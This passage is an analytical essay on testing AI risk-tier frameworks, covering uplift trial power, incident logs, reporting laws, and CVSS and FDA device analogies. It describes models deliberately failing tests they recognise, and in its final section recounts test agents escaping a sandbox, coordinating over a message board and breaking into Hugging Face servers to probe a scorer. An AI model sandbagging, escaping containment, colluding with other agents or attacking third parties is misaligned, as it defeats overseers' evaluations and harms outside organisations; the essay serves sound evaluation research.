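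Suppose the true success rate is 6.6% without models and models double it to 13.2%. The trial would then produce, on average, five completions in the internet group and ten in the model group. But with five in the internet group, the difference would be significant under the researchers' one-sided Fisher's exact test only if the model group had at least 13. Overall, the trial had about a 28% chance of detecting such a doubling.

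The figure depends slightly on the test. It would be about 39% with the one-sided *z*-test that the researchers first registered but dropped because it is unreliable with so few successes. Hong and colleagues report 36% power for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect than a doubling of the success rate.

The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

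*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 0.066 and 0.132. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or roughly 320 people per group. A one-sided test would need about 250. Either way, the trial was several times too small to detect a doubling reliably.

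METR gives the cost of the trial as $1.9 million, so one with 640 people might cost about $8 million if the cost rose in proportion. According to the same post, people who can run such a trial well are scarcer than money. The $1.9 million trial took a team of four more than a year.

### What the null result refutes

The result is evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, the trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which includes a doubling but falls well short of a fivefold improvement.

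The trial also refuted some specific predictions. Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The same forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group, which implies a 2.25-fold uplift from models, and the trial did not rule that out. They underestimated how hard the tasks were for both groups, but they may still have been right about how much models help.

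Whether a developer should care more about the ratio or the difference depends on the threat it is concerned about. If a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1%, the uplift is tenfold but adds only nine successes per thousand people who try. That increase matters a great deal if there are thousands of would-be attackers, but hardly at all if there are three. Most frameworks don't specify which measure to use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they all describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers must judge for themselves what the word means. As long as they do, a developer can accept almost any trial result without moving a model to another tier.

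The trial's baseline also differs from the one in some frameworks. The internet group used the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's governance framework compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy at the time of the trial used online resources from 2023. The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift. If novices succeed 4% of the time with the older tools, 8% with today's and 12% with a model, the uplift is threefold over the older tools but 1.5-fold over today's. A fixed baseline year keeps the standard from loosening as the internet improves, but fewer and fewer real attackers will be limited to that year's tools.

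Hong and colleagues point out other gaps between the trial and a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They also had eight weeks, while Anthropic imagined an attacker with funding and up to a year when it set its older threshold. METR's post concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

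It is also unclear whether a lack of hands-on skill held the participants back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked at one step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right materials and method from a set of options. According to the original coding, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 made choices in their final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task.

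The success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose correctly were perhaps more able in other ways too. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If bad advice caused many of the failures, a repeat of the trial could find much more uplift even if novices' manual skills were no better.

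A study of work done entirely on computers fits this explanation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models did much better than those with the internet alone, and sometimes better than experts. The two studies are compatible, because helping someone answer a question about an experiment is different from helping them carry it out. But two developers could reach opposite conclusions about which tier to choose if each relied on only one of the studies.

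### Why failing a test proves little

Uplift trials are slow, so developers rely mainly on tests of the model itself. A model that carries out a complete attack on a practice network has shown that it can attack similar networks, but a failed attempt does not prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have failed for other reasons.

OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Participants in a trial can also fail to do this. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose what had gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices using models scored 28% on a widely used test of virology troubleshooting, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.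 Some of that gap may reflect newer models, but it suggests that the novices were using much less of the models' capability than was available.

OpenAI also uses low scores to help rule out higher tiers, although a lower bound on capability can't rule out higher capability. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish easy tests from realistic ones.

| Kind of test | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
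|---|---|---|
| Easy proxy, such as explaining how a known attack works | Weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models succeed too | Good evidence against the dangerous ability, if testers elicited well |
| Realistic task, such as a complete attack on a defended practice network | Strong evidence of the ability | Weak evidence of safety, because better tools or more attempts might succeed |

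A model that cannot explain a known attack, even when skilled testers try hard to help it, is unlikely to invent a new one. Easy tests are therefore useful while models are weak. Once models pass them, developers need realistic tests, and a model's failure on those is much less reassuring than failure on an easy test.

Test failures also go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long chain of attack steps without help. In 2026 it took the leading models only months to go from stalling partway through such a chain to completing one. Anyone who had taken the early failures as evidence that automated attacks were far off would have had very little time to prepare.

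A failed test is hardest to interpret when the model may have recognised the test and held back. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time when it tries, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten failures would be good evidence that the model is less capable than that. But if it recognises the test in 80% of attempts and deliberately fails those, its success rate falls to 6% and the chance of ten failures rises to 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Testers would then learn almost nothing about the model's capability from ten failures.

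This matters most for loss of control, where hiding an ability is part of the danger. OpenAI's lowest tier for that risk includes models that can tell, if prompted, that they are being tested, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. Tier 2 covers models that can reliably evade detection under many evaluation methods. Testers should therefore expect a low score both from a model too weak for Tier 2 and from one strong enough to hide that it belongs there. Repeating the same test would not distinguish the two, so testers would need other evidence, for example from tests disguised as ordinary work, or from training a copy of the model on the task to see whether its score rises sharply.

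### The zone of ambiguity

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that introduced its rewritten policy, Anthropic admits that thresholds set in advance turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those results are not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high either, and nobody has convincing results from more realistic tests. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

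This is a serious admission because the framework depends on thresholds. If nobody can confirm or refute a claim about which tier a model belongs in, the claim gives the developer little guidance and outsiders little to check. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would make the danger clear to everyone.

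Anthropic supported the trial with 153 novices to get out of the zone, but still found the results ambiguous. One reason it gives is that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. According to METR's post, four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Participants got access to two new models partway through, one of them with less than a week to go, so the models being tested changed during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

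By November 2026, OpenAI was testing how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out by itself, in an exploratory evaluation described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). A trial of novices at the bench would miss the danger from a model that can direct automated equipment, because such a model does not need a novice with manual skill.

If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, newer and more capable models probably do too, so the finding stays useful after they are released. A null result applies safely only to the models in the trial and to weaker ones, so developers that want evidence of safety have to run new trials for more capable models.

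METR's post suggests running trials about twice a year and relying on quick tests in between. Under that schedule, a developer might operate for a few months with safeguards that turn out to be too weak. This could be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards later, but not if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back.

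### When a precaution is too strict

Developers have mostly dealt with the ambiguity by placing models in a higher tier as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had passed the threshold for them. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology.

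A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but in the second case, Anthropic said only that it could not yet rule out the dangerous ability, which can be true of a harmless model.

A precaution can still be a mistake, because it has costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the harm that the extra safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of those safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. The precaution is worth taking if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm from a model with the ability, they are worth having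 when the probability that the model has it is above 1%.

Participants in the trial could use Opus 4, among other models, so the trial bears on whether Anthropic was too strict. Nine people finished the core tasks, and four of them came from the group with models. If models make no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to have come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the group with models is about 25%. If models double the success rate, each was about twice as likely to have come from that group as from the other, and the chance is about 10%. The result is therefore about 2.4 times as probable if models have no effect as it is if they double success, which is a Bayes factor of about 2.4.

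Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 30%, and otherwise expected no effect, should have lowered it to about 15%. Lowering it to 1% would take five trials with the same result. The calculation assumes that a model becomes dangerous at a doubling and that the trial resembles a real attack. It also treats models from three companies as one, although Opus 4 might have been better or worse than the rest.

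Evidence about the cost of safeguards can show sooner whether a developer is being too strict. METR notes in its post that safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, and that this will matter more as models become more useful to scientists. Suppose a survey of biologists showed that the safeguards were costing $400 million in delayed research, not $20 million. The safeguards would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeded 20%, and a single trial that lowered the estimate to 15% would show that the developer was being too strict. To discover this, a developer has to measure what its safeguards block, which is easier than proving that a model lacks an ability.

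A developer also has to be willing to relax its protections. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the capability threshold. Nine months later, it still described the evidence as ambiguous and had strengthened the protections. That is defensible, since its newer models were more capable, but it left unresolved whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

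OpenAI found out much sooner whether its precaution with Astra was warranted. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and OpenAI designated it Critical 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for the designation before tightening security, it would have worked on the model under weaker controls for those 25 days.

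One success does not show that a developer uses precaution well, and here OpenAI was also judging its own earlier decision. A better check would be to count how many of all the models a developer had classified as a precaution turned out to have the ability. If only one in fifty did, the developer would probably have been too cautious, unless the safeguards imposed very little burden or the possible harm was enormous.

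To get that answer, developers would have to keep testing old models after losing commercial interest in them. In 2027, testers could give Opus 4 the best tools and methods developed since its release. If it still could not help novices, that would be much better evidence than its failures in 2025. The result would come too late to change Opus 4's safeguards, but it would help Anthropic judge how much caution to apply the next time it cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

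## Evidence from incident logs

A trial can show what people are able to do with a model, but not how much harm they do with it after release. Incident logs, which collect reports of harm involving AI systems, give more direct evidence of that harm. If higher tiers are more dangerous, models in those tiers should cause severe incidents more often under the same conditions. Conditions are rarely the same, mainly because developers put their strongest safeguards on the models they consider most dangerous.

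### Public databases

The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide which to accept. After two years, the database had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of reports that were informative but did not meet the entry criteria, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The paper proposed a looser category, called issues, for these reports, and defined variants as further cases that closely resemble a known incident. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), but this is not a count of harmful events, because variants don't get their own incident numbers.

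The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger log that depends on news coverage. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out the events that involve AI incidents or hazards. A hazard is something that could lead to harm. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 of these events, roughly 1,300 more than its figures had shown in mid-September. One of the September entries was a warning from China's minister of state security about AI and national security. Such a warning may count as a hazard, but a test of a tier scheme should not count it as an incident.

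Neither log measures severity the way developers' frameworks do. Annotators of the AI Incident Database can use a harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes this harm framework as fine-grained but not formal. The OECD's monitor sorts events by severity using headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs. To test OpenAI's governance framework, someone would have to review the entries to find those that involved more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

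### Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days of discovering them. The law lists four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
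- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and it sets a high bar for reporting misuse. If criminals used a model to do $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it.

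The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, and one death is enough to qualify. Serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights also count. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report them to national authorities once the Act's high-risk duties apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

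| Log | How an event enters | Size | How it treats severity | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone submits a report and editors accept it | Numbers up to 1618 by July 2026 | Labels from several taxonomies | The incidents and the reports behind them |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news articles | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 | Categories based on the text of articles | Searchable entries |
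| California, SB 53 | Developers must report; members of the public may | No public count | Four listed kinds of incident | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers and providers must report | No public count | One definition of a serious incident | No general duty to publish reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must report from January 2027 | None yet | A legal definition of a safety incident | Nothing yet |

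Mandatory reports should be better evidence than news stories because the developer knows which model was involved and what safeguards were running. But outsiders will learn little about tiers from an anonymised summary unless California breaks the figures down by tier. The state could do that without revealing which companies were responsible, provided each tier had enough incidents.

### Attempts to sort incidents by tier

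The largest attempt, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), grouped 264,776 reports, mostly English and Chinese news articles, into 54,386 incidents. It gave each incident one of four risk levels based on the EU's AI Act: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal.

Experts checked the labels of 2,285 incidents. They agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained language models on these labels. The best model chose the right tier for only 54% of the incidents in a test set, and the researchers used it to label the whole collection.

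Errors like these can make a real difference between tiers look smaller. Suppose high-risk systems caused 100 incidents and minimal-risk systems caused 20, and the software assigned 30% of each group's incidents to the other tier. The log would show 76 high-risk incidents and 44 minimal-risk ones, so a fivefold difference would appear to be less than twofold.

The number of incidents is uncertain too, because it depends on how software groups articles about the same event. On a test set with 351 known incidents, the method produced 476. An earlier, looser rule merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

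A more basic problem with using RiskNet to test the AI Act is that the labellers had already read about the harm. Someone who knows that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice may be more likely to call it high-risk than someone who sees only a product description. The tiers would then seem to predict harm partly because the labellers used the harm to assign them. Zhang and colleagues warn that their labels suit research on large groups of incidents and are not legal judgments about individual cases.

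Assigning a tier from a description of the system is easier. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) had software classify systems by their role, domain, type, input data and intended use. The software's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was 0.87 out of 1 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. The line between limited and minimal risk was much less clear. Researchers could use this method to label each system when it goes on sale and add its incidents later.

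Companies also influence which tier their systems are placed in. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a provider can declare its system not high-risk, even in a critical field, if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. The EU has published no method for calculating that risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall worry about "risk hacking", in which companies adjust the calculation or the system to get a lower classification. If many companies did this, dangerous systems would cause incidents in the lowest tier, and the tiers could appear to be in the wrong order when the systems had actually been misclassified.

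Nobody seems to have published a study that sorts logged incidents by the risk tiers developers assigned to their models. News reports often fail to identify the exact model, and developers have revised their tiers several times. A useful study would need a record of which tier each model was in on each date.

### A test of the ordering claim

Given such a record, the test has four steps:

1. Give each incident the tier that the developer had assigned to the model before the incident happened.
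2. Choose a definition of "severe" in advance, and count the severe incidents in each tier.
3. Divide each count by exposure, the amount of use over which the incidents occurred.
4. Compare the rates, allowing for any difference in safeguards.

The first step matters because a developer that moved models to a higher tier after each attack, as Google's cyber definition allows, would end up with all the severe attacks in that tier. A threshold well below catastrophe, perhaps $10 million in losses, helps with the second step because otherwise there may be almost nothing to count.

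Suppose a developer's lower-tier models, which have no special safeguards, are involved in eight severe incidents over 40 model-years (a model-year is one model in use for one year). Its higher-tier models, which have strong safeguards, are involved in two severe incidents over 20 model-years.

| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 8 | 2 |
| Model-years | 40 | 20 |
| Incidents per model-year | 0.20 | 0.10 |
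| Share of severe incidents that safeguards prevent | 0% | 80% |
| Incidents per model-year without safeguards | 0.20 | 0.50 |

At first the order looks reversed, because the lower tier's rate is twice as high. But if the higher tier's safeguards prevent 80% of severe incidents, the two that happened are only a fifth of the ten that would have happened without them. Ten incidents in 20 model-years is a rate of 0.50, and the order holds after all. In general:

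rate without safeguards = observed rate / (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of severe incidents that the safeguards prevent. In this example the order holds if *s* is above 50%.

The ordering claim is about how dangerous models would be without their safeguards, and safeguards hide that danger. The reversed rates in the table could come from a scheme with its tiers in the wrong order, but a perfect scheme could easily produce them too, since developers add protection to higher tiers to reduce incidents there. The test would be easier to interpret if the higher tier had the higher rate despite stronger safeguards. The order would then hold for any value of *s* above zero, as long as the rest of the comparison was fair.

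The log can't be used to determine *s*, and few people know its value. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) notes important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. One reason is that models change so quickly that researchers struggle to test them under realistic conditions. Red-team results are a poor substitute if the team counts attempts instead of attackers. Suppose a classifier blocks 80% of attempts, and every attacker makes five independent attempts. All five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the classifier stops only about a third of the attackers. The higher tier's rate without safeguards would then be about 0.15, and the tiers would still appear to be in the wrong order.

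Safeguards on a higher-tier model can also raise the lower tier's incident rate, because criminals they block may succeed with a lower-tier model instead. If this explains three of the eight lower-tier incidents, the lower tier's rate would otherwise have been 0.125, and the safeguards would have made that tier look more dangerous than it is.

The developer therefore has to estimate *s* from separate evidence before it sees the incident counts. For example, it could introduce a safeguard for randomly chosen groups of users at different times, if the harm is mild enough to allow a delay. If it chose *s* after seeing the counts, it could defend almost any ordering by claiming that its safeguards work extremely well.

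Even with a good estimate of *s*, ten incidents are too few to test the ordering claim. The higher tier has a third of the model-years, so if both tiers had the same true incident rate with safeguards in place, each incident would have a one-in-three chance of involving a higher-tier model. There would then be about a 30% chance that two or fewer of the ten involved higher-tier models. If safeguards prevent 80% of incidents and the tiers are equally dangerous without them, the chance that two or more of the ten involve higher-tier models is about 23%. The example is therefore weak evidence either way. With ten times as many incidents and model-years in the same proportions, the reversal in the observed rates would be very unlikely to be chance, but the doubt about the safeguards' effect would remain.

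The unadjusted rates are still useful for testing the threshold claim that lower-tier models are safe enough with the protection they have. If the developer had said it would accept at most 0.05 severe incidents per model-year, a true rate of 0.20 in the lower tier would be four times that limit. This would be a reason to strengthen protection there, even if the tiers were ordered correctly.

### A test of the coverage claim

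The claim that a framework's tiers cover every activity that causes severe harm is simpler to test, because one well-documented counterexample refutes it, even if exposure is unknown. Investigators identify the activity that caused each severe incident and check whether the framework in force at the time had a tier for it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies a similar method to corporate disclosures, matching 1,901 AI incidents with company filings and comparing the types of risk in each. For the examples it sets out in full, it gives both the filing in force on the date of the incident and a later one, so readers can see whether the company mentioned the risk beforehand or only afterwards. A study of safety frameworks should also distinguish the version in force at the time of an incident from later versions, especially because developers add and drop whole categories, as OpenAI did with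 persuasion.

RiskNet gives a rough idea of what such a study would find. About 18% of its incidents fall into a group that includes cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which developers' tiers mostly address. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for another 12%, and false or misleading information for 11%. These shares don't show that the frameworks have missed a severe risk, since most scams cost far less than $1 billion. But a thousand scams costing $2 million each would cost $2 billion in total, and a framework that defines severe harm by the single incident would not count them. Its coverage claim could then be true even though it ignored those losses.

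Incidents that fit no category are especially useful for this test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incidents their software labels "Other" may reflect new kinds of risk, not just labelling errors. The AI Incident Database's "issues" could also point to new kinds of risk, but an issue that has caused no severe harm can't refute the claim.

### How the figures can mislead

Counting incidents per model-year ignores exposure, because it treats a model with a hundred million users like one with ten thousand. Suppose the lower-tier models in the example handled eight billion sessions and the higher-tier models handled half a billion. The lower tier would have one severe incident per billion sessions and the higher tier would have four, so the incident rates would match the tier order even before any adjustment for safeguards. Developers have session counts for models that run on their own servers,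 but nobody can count the sessions of a model whose weights anyone can download. Sessions are also an imperfect unit, because a session spent attacking a network is riskier than one spent editing letters.

The public logs rely heavily on news reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous model, and companies that have suffered an embarrassing break-in may keep quiet. Suppose the press reported half of the severe incidents involving famous models and a tenth of the rest. If famous models and other models were equally dangerous and had ten severe incidents each, the log would show five for the famous models and one for the others. Coverage also shifts between subjects, and a subject can lose coverage without becoming safer. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share, some are losing it,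 and others come and go.

**Disputed causes.** A log may record that someone used AI in an attack but not establish that the attack would have failed without it. In the example, suppose investigators could confirm that the attack depended on the model in only three of the eight lower-tier incidents, but in both higher-tier ones. The lower tier's rate would then be 0.075 and the higher tier's 0.10, which restores the expected order. It makes sense to publish two counts, one of all incidents and one of confirmed cases only. If the order of the tiers differs between them, investigators have to settle the dispute over causes before anyone draws a conclusion about the tiers.

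The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), and 148 between May and July 2026. Harm may have increased, but editors may also have become better at finding it. Some of the 2025 entries concerned older events that had only just come to light. According to the two OECD pages, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but their number may still be growing, only more slowly than interest in AI.

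New reporting laws could cause a sudden jump in logged incidents. If developers disclosed 20% of severe incidents before a law and 60% after it, the log would contain three times as many even if nothing else had changed. Researchers can reduce this problem by dating incidents by when they happened and by tracking harms that were always hard to hide, such as deaths that led to court cases. Comparisons between tiers can also mislead, because a developer that monitors its higher-tier models more closely will find more incidents there, which could make the ordering claim look better supported than it is.

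### Software vulnerabilities

Computer security has a much older tier scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which researchers have tested against records of attacks. CVSS scores software flaws from 0 to 10, and US government guidance told organisations to use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first.

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared the scores of 49,599 flaws in the US national database with those of 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. Dividing the number of exploited flaws in each score group by the number of database flaws in that group gives the approximate share exploited.

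| CVSS score | Flaws in the national database | Exploited flaws | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, 9 or above | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Medium, 6 to below 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Low, below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

The scores put the flaws in the right order but were a poor guide to which ones people could ignore. About one in five exploited flaws had a low score, and more than nine in ten high-scoring flaws did not appear in Symantec's records. An organisation that fixed only the high-scoring flaws would have done a lot of unnecessary work and still been open to hundreds of known attacks.

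This comparison could mislead if the exploited flaws differed from the rest in other ways, perhaps because Symantec rarely monitored certain software. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew random samples of flaws that resembled the exploited ones in potential impact. In a later version of the work, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), they liken the method to the 1950s research that linked smoking to lung cancer. Among the matched flaws from the national database, attackers had exploited 5% of those with high or medium scores and 1.4% of those with low scores.

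They describe the gap of about 3.5 percentage points as a very small reduction in risk. For flaws included in attack kits sold on the black market, the gap between higher and lower scores was about 62 percentage points, so the sale of an attack was a far better warning than the score alone. But a flaw with a high or medium score was more than three times as likely to be exploited as one with a low score, so CVSS looks better when judged by ratios than by differences.

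The main defence of CVSS is that it was never meant to measure risk. Allodi makes the same point in his doctoral thesis, calling the base score a technical measure of severity. On that view, the study showed that severity should not be treated as risk, but did not show that the scores were wrong. AI developers could similarly say that their tiers describe capability, but they would then have no reason to attach different safeguards to each tier.

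People at Black Hat, a security conference, also asked how the choice of matching variables affected the results, and Allodi and Massacci added an appendix with the alternatives. Impact is one component of the CVSS score, so matching flaws by impact may remove part of the difference the score is supposed to capture. The Symantec data also missed many attacks aimed at particular organisations, and it recorded whether attackers had used a flaw but not how often.

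Safeguards may have distorted this comparison too. If organisations followed the guidance and fixed high-scoring flaws first, attackers would have had less to gain from exploiting them, and the scores would look less accurate than they were. Inconsistent scoring could have the same effect. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) drew on interviews with three experienced evaluators to identify several kinds of flaw, and parts of the instructions, that might lead people to score the same flaw differently.

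### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into tiers by risk. High-risk devices such as pacemakers generally need premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer has to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from a clinical trial. Moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs usually go through an easier process called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

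*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had judged could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) process, 21 (19%) had received premarket approval, and eight (7%) had been exempt from review. The paper concluded that the process needed reform because most of these recalls involved devices that the FDA had examined less strictly.

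AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, replied that other reports showed a good safety record for 510(k) devices, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. One of those reports had industry ties. But the study was also open to a serious statistical objection, because it counted recalls without dividing by the number of devices. The FDA cleared 48,402 devices through the 510(k) process between 1996 and 2009, according to Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*. With so many on the market, they could account for most recalls even if each was fairly safe.

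*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) calculated recall rates for every device that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. It followed the devices until the end of 2019 and accounted for how long each had been on the market.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
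| Devices with a high-risk recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

At any given time, a device with premarket approval was about 7.3 times as likely to have its first high-risk recall as a 510(k) device (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1). The ordering claim therefore held, even though devices in the higher tier had been through stricter checks. Zuckerman's percentages could mislead, because about 99% of the new devices in the same data had 510(k) clearance. If the mix was similar in the earlier period, the 510(k) devices' 71% share of high-risk recalls was much less than their share of all devices.

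The new result depended on what counts as a device. Manufacturers often change an approved device by filing a supplement, and Dubin and colleagues followed the FDA in treating all versions as one device. They suspect that an earlier study, which reported nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval in nine years and a 0.45% chance of a high-risk recall, counted supplements separately. Their own method has the opposite weakness, because the FDA lists a recall under the original device even when a supplement caused the fault, so the recalls of many versions are divided by the number of originals. AI developers often update their models, so anyone comparing incident rates has to decide in advance whether an update counts as a new model.

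Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues note that devices with premarket approval are studied more often after they reach the market, which could reveal more faults. Devices that doctors use more often are more likely to produce reports of problems, and the study counted years on the market, not patients.

Zuckerman could still be right to worry about the easier process, because a low recall rate across a very large number of devices can add up to a lot of harm. In Dubin's data, 216 devices with 510(k) clearance had high-risk recalls, compared with 16 with premarket approval. Whether the FDA should have demanded more evidence for those 216 depends on how many of their faults a clinical trial would have caught, which the recall counts don't show.

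## Evidence from post-incident reviews

A post-incident review is meant to explain why an incident happened, and a good explanation can show which of the five claims failed. An incident log might record that AI agents (models that act on their own using software tools) broke into a company's servers, but it would probably not record which tier the developer had put the models in, whether the monitoring was on, or who had seen warning signs.

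According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log all cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. The investigators, ideally independent researchers, would ask what "motives" drove an agent and how its training produced them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof.

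The incident involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High, not Critical, for cyber. The other, an internal research model of similar scale, did most of the damage. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it. OpenAI's public summary doesn't give the internal model a tier, but the model can't have been designated Critical, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls Astra the first model at that level.

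In an internal evaluation, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the most the models could do. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep each agent away from the internet and from the other agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and some private data.

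Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up on the board as one that a model had solved before, which is the kind of clue about causes that a log entry lacks.

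Investigators' explanation of why the agents broke in changed as they read more. OpenAI (2026) first said, on July 21, that the models had done it to get the test solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the break-in seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

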